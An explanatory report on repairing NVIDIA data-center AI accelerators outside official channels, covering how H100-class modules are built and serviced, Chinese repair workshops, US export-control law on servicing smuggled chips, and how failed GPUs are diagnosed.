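# Repairing AI accelerators without the manufacturer: board rework, memory faults and salvaged parts

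## The parts of an AI accelerator and how makers normally service them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA, such as the A100 of 2020 and the H100 of 2022, which are usually installed eight to a server. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each. When one fails, the owner normally sends it back and gets a replacement.

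Some owners cannot do that. US export controls keep NVIDIA from supplying many of its accelerators to China, and buyers of second-hand units have no support contract. The alternative is independent repair, which is most visible in the workshops of Shenzhen. There is little public evidence of how well it works. Few people have measured success rates, and the repairers who give figures have a service to sell. Much of what outsiders know about fixing GPUs comes from gaming cards, whose memory sits in a different place from an H100's, and this difference matters a great deal for repair.

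### From the die to the server

The die at the center of an H100 is the piece of silicon that does the computing. It measures 814 square millimetres, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it on its N4 process, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's Hopper H100 pictured, features 80GB HBM3 memory and impressive VRM*.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die. Each stack has eight or twelve memory chips on top of a base chip that handles communication. This memory is fast because its connection to the processor is wide. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between the processor and a single stack of the recent HBM3E generation, which is more than a circuit board can carry in so small a space. The die and the stacks therefore sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains only this fine wiring. The interposer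 sits on a base with a grid of solder balls on its underside. The die, stacks, interposer and base together form the package.

TechInsights, in its *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, measured the package at 58.4 by 55.2 millimetres and 5.5 millimetres thick, with six 16-gigabyte memory stacks. The package came from a Grace Hopper "superchip", which joins the H100's type of die to an NVIDIA central processor, so a plain H100's dimensions could differ slightly. The H100 also has six stack positions but only 80 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA told ServeTheHome that five positions are active and the sixth is there for manufacturing yield or structural support. Tom's Hardware, in *Nvidia's Hopper H100 SXM5 Pictured*, attributed the missing 16 gigabytes partly to error correction. NVIDIA's explanation fits better because the H100's memory connection is 5,120 bits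 wide, which is five stacks at 1,024 bits each. Each active stack holds a fifth of the memory, all of which may be unreliable if that stack is faulty.

The solder balls join the package to a circuit board, forming a module. The H100 comes as a card that fits an ordinary expansion slot and as an SXM5 board that plugs into a proprietary socket through connectors on its underside. Power circuits take up most of the SXM5 board, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*. The module can draw 700 watts, and the die runs at roughly one volt, so these circuits have to deliver several hundred amperes. They split the load among rows of power stages, small chips that lower the supply voltage by switching current.

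Eight SXM modules fasten to one baseboard, a large board with switch chips that let them exchange data directly. The rest of the server consists of ordinary computer parts: central processors, memory sticks, network cards, drives, fans and power supplies. NVIDIA sells complete servers under the name DGX. It also sells the baseboard with its eight modules to companies such as Lenovo and Dell, which build their own servers around it.

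### What each layer costs and who can make it

Very few companies can make an accelerator's die, package and memory. TSMC makes the die and assembles the package, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the memory, according to the research group Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The board's power chips, capacitors and connectors come from a much wider range of companies. Patel and Wong (2023) reported in *AI Server Cost Analysis* that Monolithic Power Systems was the main supplier of power components for the H100 in 2023, with Vicor a distant second.

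The clearest public cost breakdown is for the B200, a newer NVIDIA accelerator with two dies and 192 gigabytes of memory. The figures below are estimates from Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. The last line is the total minus the other lines.

| Part of a B200 module | Who makes it | Estimated production cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | $2,900 |
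| Interposer and package assembly | TSMC | $1,100 |
| Packages lost in assembly | TSMC | about $1,000 |
| Two dies | TSMC | $900 |
| Board, power circuits, final assembly and testing | various suppliers | about $500 |

The third line matters for repair because when a finished package fails its test at the factory, the dies and memory stacks inside it are a total loss, and Epoch AI spreads their cost over the packages that pass. That manufacturers write off the contents of a bad package suggests a workshop would struggle to open one and replace a part.

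For a fault inside the package, the relevant price for an owner is that of a whole module, not any of the sums above. One 24-gigabyte stack for a B200 costs about $360, at about $15 a gigabyte, but an owner who bought one would still need a way to fit it. *Data Center GPU Prices* (Laurent, 2026) collects estimates of $25,000 to $31,000 for an H100 in August 2026, and $250,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight. These come from sellers' price guides, not recorded sales, so they indicate little more than the order of magnitude. IntuitionLabs cites about $216,000 for a baseboard with eight H100s, or $27,000 a module, which is at least consistent with those estimates.

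An analyst at the investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100 costs about $3,100 to produce, Tom's Hardware reported. At current prices, an owner without a warranty pays eight to ten times that for a replacement. This probably explains much of why NVIDIA replaces modules while owners try to have them repaired. NVIDIA can supply a new module for less than the cost of many hours of skilled labor, but an owner who would otherwise have to buy one can afford to pay a repairer several thousand dollars for a decent chance of success.

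Boards, power parts and similar components are the cheapest group of parts in an accelerator and the ones a repairer can work on, but a single failure among them can leave the rest unusable. Epoch AI estimates that, across the accelerators of four large American designers, this group fell from 15% of component spending in early 2024 to about 9% in late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

### Three levels of repair

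Repair work on an accelerator falls into three levels, according to how deep the technician goes.

The shallowest level of service is swapping a field-replaceable unit, which is any part a technician can exchange in the data center without soldering, such as a fan or a complete H100 module. The removed part leaves the building with its fault unrepaired.

Board-level repair means replacing or resoldering parts on the module without opening the package. It includes changing a burnt power stage, or removing the entire package, renewing its solder balls and putting it back.

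Package-level repair means replacing a part inside the package, such as one memory stack. The joints there are far finer than those on the board, and whether anyone can rework them reliably is an open question.

Official field service stops at the first level. In Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module*, a trained technician needs a second person and a lift that can bear 181 kilograms. They shut the server down, remove its power supplies, front fans and drives, and slide the section with the accelerators onto the lift. After removing a further power assembly and the module's plastic cover, they place a guide over the heat sink, loosen four screws with a torque screwdriver and lift the module out by hand. Lenovo forbids technicians to separate the GPU from its heat sink, because "GPU and heat sink is one part." If a connector on the module or the baseboard is damaged, technicians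 must replace that board with a new one, although a connector is the sort of part a board repairer would change.

Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR680a V3 硬體維護手冊* (2024), the Chinese edition of a hardware maintenance manual for an eight-accelerator server, lists procedures for parts from the drives to the baseboard, all of which involve replacing a complete part. Dell similarly has its technicians remove an H100 with a screwdriver.

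NVIDIA gives owners of its own servers even less freedom. Its list of parts that DGX H100 customers may replace themselves includes fans, power supplies, drives, memory sticks, network cards and the battery, but not the accelerators. Customers may fit only replacements supplied by NVIDIA. For the DGX GB200, which uses the newer Blackwell generation, NVIDIA (2025) cut the list to the power supply, the module that manages the power supplies, and the cache drive.

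### The official channel

Manufacturers usually cover their hardware for three years. NVIDIA includes three years of hardware and software support with a new DGX system and also offers four- and five-year contracts. GIGABYTE's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* sets a three-year warranty for standard servers, provided the customer bought the machine through an authorized channel and has made no unauthorized structural changes to it.

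During that time, the customer mostly gets replacements. Under NVIDIA's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023), once the company approves a return, it ships a replacement part or system by the next business day, often before the customer has sent back the old one. Some customers can pay extra for delivery within four hours. The customer then has ten days to hand the failed part to the carrier, or else owes its list price. Owners who use NVIDIA's service therefore give up their dead modules almost at once, so the dead modules that could be salvaged for parts tend to accumulate with owners who don't use it. NVIDIA also reserves the right to supply refurbished parts, so presumably somebody repairs at least some of the returned modules, but the terms don't specify how many or how.

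Approval for a return depends mainly on the results of NVIDIA's field diagnostic, a program that tests the accelerator's arithmetic, data transfers and memory. Customers usually have to run it before they can start an authorized return, or RMA, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage*. They have to ask the company that sold them the server when and how to run it. NVIDIA's *HW Field Diag* (2023) explains that the program prints a pass, a fail or a request to retest, and writes a binary log for NVIDIA's engineers.

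If the card passes, the customer can still request a return, but NVIDIA asks for proof that the fault is in the card and not the server, according to its *RMA Process* (2023), an older checklist for Tesla data-center cards. The customer checks the power cables, reseats the card, tries a known good card in its place and, if possible, tests the suspect card in another machine. The request should also describe the program that was running, how often the failure occurs and how to reproduce it. Faults that appear only with error correction switched off do not qualify.

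An accelerator can use spare rows of memory in place of bad ones. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, it qualifies for return when this mechanism fails, for example after 512 substitutions, and the field diagnostic confirms the failure. NVIDIA starts the return only after one of its engineers has verified the fault and the customer's entitlement.

The entitlement belongs to the original customer and ends when the machine changes hands, so a second-hand buyer has none. NVIDIA also excludes damage from repairs by anyone but itself and its authorized representatives, and it voids the cover if the owner removes the original hardware case to do the work. An owner who tries board-level repair on a module still under contract therefore gives up the contract. On-site help is available only in some places, and NVIDIA pays for shipping only if the goods are cleared for export, which an owner in a restricted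 country cannot arrange.

An owner outside the channel loses both the free replacement and the support portal, where customers download firmware and get an engineer to look at their logs. Without the portal, the binary file from the field diagnostic is of little use. NVIDIA does not sell SXM5 modules separately at retail, as Tom's Hardware noted when the H100 appeared, so the owner has to buy a second-hand module or get the faulty one repaired.

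### How gaming cards differ

NVIDIA's *Graphics Cards Warranty Information*, which covers the company's own gaming cards, also sets a three-year term, but it commits NVIDIA to repairing a defective card and replacing it only if repair is impossible. Independent repairers have worked on such cards for years. The cards are common, a failed one is cheap enough to practice on, and any desktop computer can serve as a test bench, whereas an SXM module won't start without its special socket.

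The most important difference is the memory. A gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has twelve memory chips, each in its own small package, on the circuit board around the GPU. They connect to the GPU over 384 data wires, few enough to fit on a circuit board. If one chip fails, a technician can heat it, lift it off and solder on another, which is board-level repair. In an H100, the memory is inside the same package as the GPU and connects to it through the interposer, so the same fault calls for package-level repair.

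Experience with gaming cards is therefore a fair guide to only some faults. A dead power stage or a cracked connector is much the same problem on either kind of board, though the H100 packs its power circuits more tightly and runs more current through them. Removing the whole package is similar in principle but harder in practice, because the heat can damage any of the several memory stacks it holds. A repairer's record with gaming-card memory is almost no help in predicting whether they can fix an H100's. This is a serious limitation because Patel and colleagues name high-bandwidth memory as the leading cause of GPU failures at the largest data-center operators.

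Some of NVIDIA's data-center cards, such as the L40S, have their memory on the board. For a repairer, these have more in common with a gaming card than with an H100.

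## The independent repair trade in China and the law around it

Some people who repair data-center accelerators in China learned the work on gaming cards. The fullest account of their trade is a July 2025 Reuters article by Che Pan and Casey Hall, which BNN Bloomberg reprinted as *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*.

### What the workshops told Reuters

About a dozen small companies in China were offering to repair advanced NVIDIA accelerators by mid-2025, according to two of them, both in Shenzhen. The two said they mostly repaired H100s, along with A100s and various other chips. The US government barred sales of the H100 and A100 to China in September 2022, when the A100 had been on the market for more than two years and the H100 had not yet launched. Some of China's A100s therefore arrived lawfully, but almost any H100 there must have been brought in in violation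 of US rules.

The larger firm had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before it took up AI accelerators in late 2024. Business was good enough that its owners set up a separate company that repairs up to 500 accelerators a month. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each, depending on how complicated the problem is. Its social media ads show a room with space for 256 servers, where technicians recreate a customer's data center to test their repairs.

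The smaller firm rented out GPUs until 2025, when it switched to repairing them. It told Reuters that it could handle up to 200 AI chips a month and charged about 10% of each chip's original selling price. At that rate, repairing a module that cost $25,000 new would cost about $2,500, which is within the larger firm's price range.

Repairers generally offer software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of faults in the circuit board and the GPU's memory, and replacement of broken parts. These jobs range from work any data-center technician could do to some of the hardest repairs on an accelerator.

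Many of the A100s and H100s in China have run around the clock for years, and more of them are now failing. People in the industry told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on how heavily it is used and how well it is maintained. This range is an impression from the trade, not a measured failure rate, since repairers don't know how many units haven't failed.

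NVIDIA cannot legally supply repairs or replacements for restricted products in China. A spokesperson told the agency that running them without the company's backing is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically." NVIDIA has an interest in saying so, and owners who pay for hundreds of repairs a month evidently disagree about the economics. The technical claim is stronger, since these owners have no access to NVIDIA's support portal.

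### How far to trust the figures

Both monthly volumes are upper limits. "Up to 500" may describe one very good month, and 200 is what the smaller firm said it could do, which may be more than it does. Neither firm said how many units arrived, how many it fixed or how many failed again, so nobody can calculate a return-to-service rate (the share of failed units that repair puts back into lasting use). The counts may also mix easy and difficult work, since replacing a fan and replacing every solder joint under an H100 could each count as one repaired chip.

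The test room raises a similar doubt, because its size is poor evidence of how much repair work goes on there. With eight accelerators each, 256 servers would hold 2,048, about four times the most the firm repairs in a month. If these were H100 modules at full load, they alone would draw about 1.4 megawatts. The firm may use only part of the room, or may also use it for other business.

Later articles made the trade look bigger and more capable than Reuters had. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* estimated tens of thousands of repairs a year by assuming that roughly twelve firms each matched the larger firm's 500 a month. Twelve firms at that rate would repair 72,000 chips a year. There is no evidence that the other firms are as large, and the only other one with a published figure claims less than half as much. Together, the two firms could repair at most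 8,400 a year. The number of accelerators this could keep in service depends on how often they fail and how long the repairs last.

Techzine's *Illegal Nvidia chips repaired en masse in China* lists memory chips among the parts that the smaller firm replaces. The original Reuters article reported only that repairers generally diagnose and fix memory faults. Replacing memory on an H100 would mean package-level repair, which is much harder than anything Reuters described. Fixing a memory fault can be much simpler, such as switching to spare rows.

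The repairers spoke anonymously because they didn't want attention from the American or Chinese authorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, they also have legal businesses fixing products such as gaming cards and laptops, and want to avoid conflict with NVIDIA. Because the firms are unnamed, outsiders can't ask their customers how the repairs have held up.

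Reuters took the repair industry's rapid growth as a sign that smugglers had brought in a significant number of NVIDIA chips. That inference is reasonable for H100s but weaker for A100s, because some of those were imported legally and are now old.

Reporting since July 2025 has mostly covered prices, smuggling and legislation, so these volumes appear to be the latest available. There is little sign so far of a repair trade in the newer Blackwell units. They were reaching China by mid-2025, when traders told Reuters that a server with eight B200s cost more than 3 million yuan (about $418,000), but most are probably too new to have worn out. A smuggled unit has no usable warranty, so its owner will need an independent repairer when it fails.

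### Gamers Nexus's visits and a repairer in Japan

Gamers Nexus, an American outlet that reviews computer hardware, sent a team through Hong Kong, Shenzhen, Zhengzhou, Huizhou and Taipei for *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), first released as a video in August of that year. The team recorded over 12 hours of interviews and described the repair shops as ordinary businesses that sometimes work on export-controlled GPUs. This matches what the larger Shenzhen firm told Reuters.

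Some repair shops in China were taking valuable chips from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modifying them by hand to make cards with more memory than NVIDIA's official versions. One repairer considered it routine to remove a GPU from its board and reball it, which means replacing the grid of solder balls underneath.

This is good evidence that some Chinese workshops do difficult soldering routinely, and that the skill isn't confined to Shenzhen. It is weaker evidence about A100s and H100s, because a workshop can add memory only to a card that has its memory chips on the circuit board, as gaming cards do. The repairer's confidence also doesn't show how many GPUs survived.

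Gamers Nexus also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who bought graphics cards, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China in violation of US export law. Some of the GPUs that Chinese workshops solder onto new boards may therefore come from working cards as well as dead ones.

Ensei, a company registered in Hong Kong that does its repairs in Japan, gives the most detailed public terms. Its undated sales page, *H100 failed?*, offers repairs to the H100, as a card or an SXM5 module, and to the SXM5 module of the H200, a later version with more memory. Prices run from $2,000 to $8,000, with damaged connectors at the lower end and memory work at the upper end. The company claims it can replace individual memory stacks, which would be package-level repair.

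A customer ships the unit to Japan, and Ensei diagnoses it in one to three working days and quotes a price. The repair takes another three to seven working days. If Ensei can't fix the unit, the customer pays $350 for the diagnosis and gets a report with X-ray images. Ensei offers to send an engineer to the customer's data center anywhere in the world. It gives discounts of 15% on 10 or more units and 20% on 50 or more. It buys its parts through Chinese suppliers.

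It turns away A100s, gaming cards and boards with severe physical damage. It also refuses B100s and B200s, saying they are still under NVIDIA's warranty. That warranty covers official customers, but not the owner of a smuggled B200 in China.

Ensei guarantees its repairs for 90 days, compared with NVIDIA's usual three years for a new unit, and will fix the same fault again for free in that time. After that, the owner carries the risk, though the short guarantee doesn't show that the repairs fail early. Ensei's page gives no success rate, number of completed repairs or named customer. Its claim that repair costs 10 to 25% of replacement is a little generous, since the top fee of $8,000 is 32% of the lowest replacement price it cites, $25,000.

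The no-fix, no-fee terms are perhaps more informative than the technical claims. A company that earns only $350 when a repair fails has good reason to reject hopeless units, so even an honest success rate could be higher than the rate for all failed H100s.

### Why owners pay for repairs

NVIDIA hardware became scarcer in China during 2026. In June, James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000 after a crackdown on smugglers and a customs freeze. Buyers were also repurposing gaming GPUs for AI work.

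The newest hardware is far more expensive. On November 9, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) put the black-market price of Blackwell B300s at $2.8 million a rack. Later that month, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported prices of up to $3.4 million a server, five to six times the American price.

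The table compares these prices with the larger Shenzhen firm's top fee. It assumes eight modules per server and treats the $2.8 million rack as one server. The H100 figures are the sellers' estimates that Laurent collected, and they are not specific to China.

| Accelerator | Price of a server | Price per module | A $2,800 repair as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 in China, before prices tripled | about $27,000 | about $3,400 | 82% |
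| A100 in China, June 2026 | up to $82,000 | up to $10,250 | 27% |
| H100, August 2026 | $250,000 to $320,000 | $25,000 to $31,000 | 9 to 11% |
| B300 in China, November 2026 | $2.8 million to $3.4 million | $350,000 to $425,000 | under 1% |

If a workshop charges the full fee whether or not the repair succeeds, the last column also gives the chance of success at which the owner breaks even. This ignores shipping, lost working time and the possibility that a repaired unit will fail sooner than a replacement. Before prices rose, a $2,800 repair of a dead A100 needed about a four in five chance of success to be worthwhile. By June 2026, slightly better than one in four was enough. The fee dates from 2025, though, and workshops may have raised it since.

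The owner of a broken B300 should be willing to pay for even a small chance of a successful repair. A workshop that learned to repair one could charge much more than $2,800, so workshops have a strong incentive to learn. That incentive may start a Blackwell repair trade, though practicing on units worth $350,000 is expensive.

Chinese universities are still buying old accelerators that they will have to maintain without NVIDIA. Reuters found that four of them had acquired servers with restricted AI chips within a year, according to DW's Chinese-language report *北航、哈工大等近期入手搭载敏感、高端AI芯片的超微服务器*. Beihang University announced the purchase of a server with four A100s in March 2026, and the Harbin Institute of Technology had announced the purchase of one with eight in July 2025. Both universities have close ties to the Chinese military and are on a US export blacklist. It is unclear where the servers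 came from.

Owners have limited lawful alternatives. NVIDIA designed the H20 to comply with US restrictions, and in July 2025 a server with eight of them was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan (about $139,400). The H20 is meant for running finished models, and companies that train large models prefer H100s, Reuters reported. Chinese companies can also rent accelerators in other countries. That became harder in late 2026, when NVIDIA's cloud partners abroad faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business, according to Downing.

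The H200 is the most powerful NVIDIA accelerator that Chinese companies can buy lawfully, and few have received any. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, used to presume that it would refuse licenses to export the H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now decides case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the exports won't make American customers wait longer and that total shipments to China and Macau won't exceed half of what US customers received. An independent American laboratory must also test each shipment.

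The first Nvidia H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 units, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that means Hong Kong, which lacks the power to run them. Most owners of aging A100s and H100s still have no prospect of an official replacement.

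### What the law says about repairing a smuggled accelerator

Reuters reported that China does not prohibit buying, selling or repairing NVIDIA GPUs. The legal risk comes from the United States, whose export rules still apply to a product after it has left the country. They also cover many foreign-made products that depend on American technology.

The most relevant rule is General Prohibition Ten, at 15 CFR 736.2(b)(10) in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, store, use, transport "or otherwise service" a controlled item, in whole or in part, if they know that someone has violated the export rules in connection with it or is about to. No license exception applies, so anyone who wants to do these things lawfully needs permission from BIS. BIS also lists a matching offense at 15 CFR 764.2(e).

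General Prohibition Ten does not define "service". A separate BIS rule on replacement parts defines servicing, for its own purposes, as inspection, testing, calibration or repair. If the word has the same meaning here, even a paid diagnosis of a smuggled H100 is a violation. Because "service" follows "transport, forward", it could also be read as handling goods in general, but that broader reading would probably still include repair.

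Much therefore depends on what the repairer knows. Under the export rules, knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" of a violation, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *BIS lays groundwork for more high probability based enforcement*. A Shenzhen workshop that receives an H100 from a Chinese owner would find it hard to deny such awareness, because the H100 has never been on general sale in China. An A100, however, could have arrived before September 2022, and repairing a lawfully imported one would not by itself breach General Prohibition Ten. Repairing an A100 is harder to defend if it is in a server that its owner bought last year from an unknown source.

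The prohibition covers people outside the United States as well as Americans, according to Mondaq's *BIS rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and issues guidance*, a legal commentary on BIS's May 2025 announcements. BIS warned that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating the prohibition, because Huawei had probably developed or produced the chips in breach of US controls. If BIS can apply the prohibition to using these chips, it could presumably apply it to repairing them too.

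BIS enforcement probably poses little practical risk to a Shenzhen workshop with no American customers, suppliers or bank accounts. A firm with business abroad is more exposed. Ensei accepts units from anywhere and arranges the customs paperwork, and its page lists no check on how owners obtained them. If a Chinese customer sent it a smuggled H100, the repair could violate General Prohibition Ten, and shipping the H100 back to China would also need a US license.

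Americans, wherever they live, also need a license from BIS to perform any service, including repair, that they know will support Chinese military intelligence. This applies even to equipment that the ordinary export rules don't cover.

### Replacement parts and official service for licensed H200s

US rules allow official service for equipment that reached China lawfully. An exporter can send certain replacements without a new license under an exception called RPL. The exception is set out in *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of its federal regulations. RPL has two main branches, one for parts and one for complete products.

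The branch for parts lets an exporter send one new part for each defective or worn one. "Parts" includes circuit boards with components mounted on them, so a complete SXM module should qualify as a part of a server. A baseboard with eight modules might not, because the definition excludes major subsystems. The original equipment must have been exported lawfully, and the sender must be the original exporter or have confirmed that the export was authorized. The old part must be destroyed or returned to the supplier, and the new part must not improve the machine's performance.

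The provision for complete products lets an exporter replace a defective unit that it shipped under a license. For China, the exporter may charge only for transport and labor. This resembles a warranty exchange, and BIS excludes equipment that has worn out from normal use. The text includes no test for distinguishing a worn-out accelerator from a defective one. After several years of continuous operation, the two could be hard to tell apart, and even a lawful owner might then have to rely on independent repair.

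Neither branch of RPL lets a Chinese owner build up a reserve, because exporters may not use it to send parts or complete units for storage as future spares. If the original license included spares, the exporter may replace them as the owner uses them, which keeps the reserve at its authorized size.

BIS blocks most license exceptions for advanced AI chips going to China, but RPL remains available, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*. An H200 that ByteDance or Tencent imported under a license can therefore apparently receive official parts and replacements. The owner may also be able to send it abroad for repair and get it back, since RPL covers equipment sent to the United States or another country for servicing. However, BIS can require in a license that later replacement parts have their own licenses, in which case RPL's provision for parts doesn't apply. Outsiders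 can't check whether a license includes this condition.

None of this is available for a smuggled H100. NVIDIA is not allowed to send even a replacement module, because the H100 was not legally exported. Exporting loose stacks of high-bandwidth memory to China also requires a license, so a workshop that could fit one would still have trouble buying a new one legally.

In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 31, 2026), BIS confirmed that exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. It added that genuine operators of Chinese companies' data centers in other countries who otherwise follow the rules don't have to stop using or servicing their chips because of this guidance, at least until further notice. This assurance does not cover workshops that repair smuggled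 units.

### Bills to track chips

Congress is considering measures that would make smuggling harder. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three export-control bills to the annual defense bill, and Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The bill most relevant to repair is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are after export. This could be a data center inspection, a statement from the company that owns the chips or a signal from the GPU itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."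 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this is too slow. Rehman also points out that the inspections need only be periodic. An owner of smuggled chips who can predict an inspection can move the chips beforehand.

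Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop NVIDIA from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed the package on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On December 8 a senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill, which would tighten China's access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within days. Congress had not yet passed the bill.

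Location checks would do little about the A100s and H100s already in Chinese data centers, because their owners would be unlikely to agree to inspections or install tracking software. The checks would affect the workshops indirectly. If fewer accelerators reach the black market, the old ones will become more valuable, and owners will have more reason to repair them.

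## Diagnosing a failed accelerator and deciding whether to repair it

A loose cable, a bad socket on the baseboard or a software bug can cause the same symptoms as a failed H100. Technicians therefore begin with the simplest checks and take a module to the workbench only after ruling out the rest of the server.

### Error logs and diagnostic programs

When an NVIDIA GPU has an error, its driver usually writes a numbered message called an Xid to the server's log. NVIDIA's *GPU Debug Guidelines* (2026) list the most common ones. Xid 48 means a memory error too large for error correction to fix. Xid 74 means an error on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. Xid 79 means the GPU has "fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer reach it. Xid 13 can come from faulty hardware or from a bug in the user's program.

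An Xid number alone rarely identifies the cause. An Xid 74 message, for example, contains a code that the technician has to decode. Some values mean a probable hardware fault, while others mean a weak signal, for which NVIDIA advises checking the connectors. The rules in NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* also depend on which other Xids are present or absent, so the technician should save the complete log before resetting anything. For several serious codes, including Xid 79, NVIDIA advises reporting the problem to the company that sold the server, which is unlikely to help the owner of a smuggled H100.

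Dell's *PowerEdge* support note on the XE9680, an eight-GPU server, describes GPU modules that disappear with Xid 74 or 79 errors although they may be healthy. The cause is often errors in the retimers, chips that restore signals travelling between the modules and the rest of the server. The missing GPUs may come back after a full power cycle, and different ones may disappear next time. Dell's first step is a firmware update. In March 2026, Dell listed the right firmware version for the H100 and H200, but only "TBD" for the H800 and H20, which NVIDIA designed for China.

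After reading the logs, the technician runs diagnostic programs. *Proactive prevention* (Ketkar and abhijithmp) describes what Google Cloud uses each one for. The basic tool nvidia-smi reports whether the GPU is present and whether its power and clock speed are normal. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) checks for memory errors, overheating, power problems and bad connections, and its long test takes about 30 minutes. The field diagnostic tests the hardware at a lower level, and NVIDIA considers it the authoritative check.

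None of these programs can test a GPU that the server can't detect. They also don't identify the broken component. A memory test, for example, could fail because a memory stack is bad or because a working stack is poorly powered.

A GPU can pass a diagnostic test and still be faulty. Exxact's *GPU Hardware Failure*, a server builder's summary of 652 support tickets, lists at least 40 in which the fault appeared only under load or heat. A few GPUs passed Exxact's own bench tests but had to be replaced after customers reproduced the failure.

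### Reseating the module and trying it in another slot

If the diagnostics fail, the next step is to remove the GPU and put it back. For a plug-in card, Lenovo's *409-900-000 : NVIDIA User Diagnostic Test Failed* and NVIDIA's checklist for returns give much the same steps: reseating the card, checking its power, then testing it in a server known to work. Dell's *PowerEdge* guide to overheating and undetected GPUs recommends updating the firmware before trying another slot. Exxact also has technicians put a good GPU in the suspect slot.

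If a fault follows the GPU to another slot, the GPU is probably faulty, but if it stays with the original slot, the technician should suspect the baseboard, power supply or wiring. Exxact lists more than 200 tickets in which a fault elsewhere in the machine looked like a GPU failure, and about 85 in which the GPU failed wherever technicians put it. These counts are not failure rates, since a ticket can fall into both categories and many of the products are gaming or workstation cards. Still, they suggest that an owner who scraps modules without trying them elsewhere will throw away some good ones.

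Moving an SXM module takes more work because reaching it requires two people and a lift. While the module is out, the technician should check for damaged connectors and debris in the sockets. Confusing socket and slot numbers can also lead a technician to remove a healthy module. In Lenovo's eight-GPU server, for example, the management software lists the module in socket 2 as slot 24.

Swapping two modules on the same baseboard is the quickest test, but it can miss a fault that affects the whole baseboard. Trying the module in a second server is more reliable. A technician who suspects a short circuit should measure the module first, since plugging it in could damage the second server.

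### Google's automated diagnosis

Google has automated the search for the faulty unit among the more than 100 field-replaceable units in each machine. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Google had run for six months in more than 50 clusters.

HardwareDx represents the machine as a graph, with parts as points and physical connections as links. It attaches test results, sensor readings, error messages and earlier repairs to the relevant parts. A neural network uses this information to estimate the probability that each replaceable unit is faulty. When the estimate exceeds 50%, the technician receives the next step in a set plan for that kind of unit. For a central processor, the plan is to reseat it, then replace it, then replace the motherboard. The machine is retested after each step.

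More than 95% of the units that HardwareDx flags are faulty (its precision), and it flags more than 95% of the faulty units (its recall). Both figures are based on the judgments of experts who studied the cases afterwards, and the team admits these judgments can be ambiguous.

Google also ran a live trial, randomly assigning machines to HardwareDx or to its older system of many hundreds of hand-written rules. On H100 machines, HardwareDx cut average downtime by 18.3%. That result comes from only 225 repair cases and has a standard error of 7.6 percentage points, so the true reduction could plausibly be from 3% to 33%. On TPUs, Google's own accelerators, the reduction was 16.1% over 2,567 cases, with a standard error of 2.6 points.

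Some of the findings would help a technician without such software. One missing GPU usually means a faulty GPU. If two GPUs are missing and share a chain of PCIe connections, which link GPUs to central processors, the fault is more likely to be in the chain. When several GPUs were missing, HardwareDx recommended repairing the PCIe connections in 76% of cases and the GPUs in only 8.5%.

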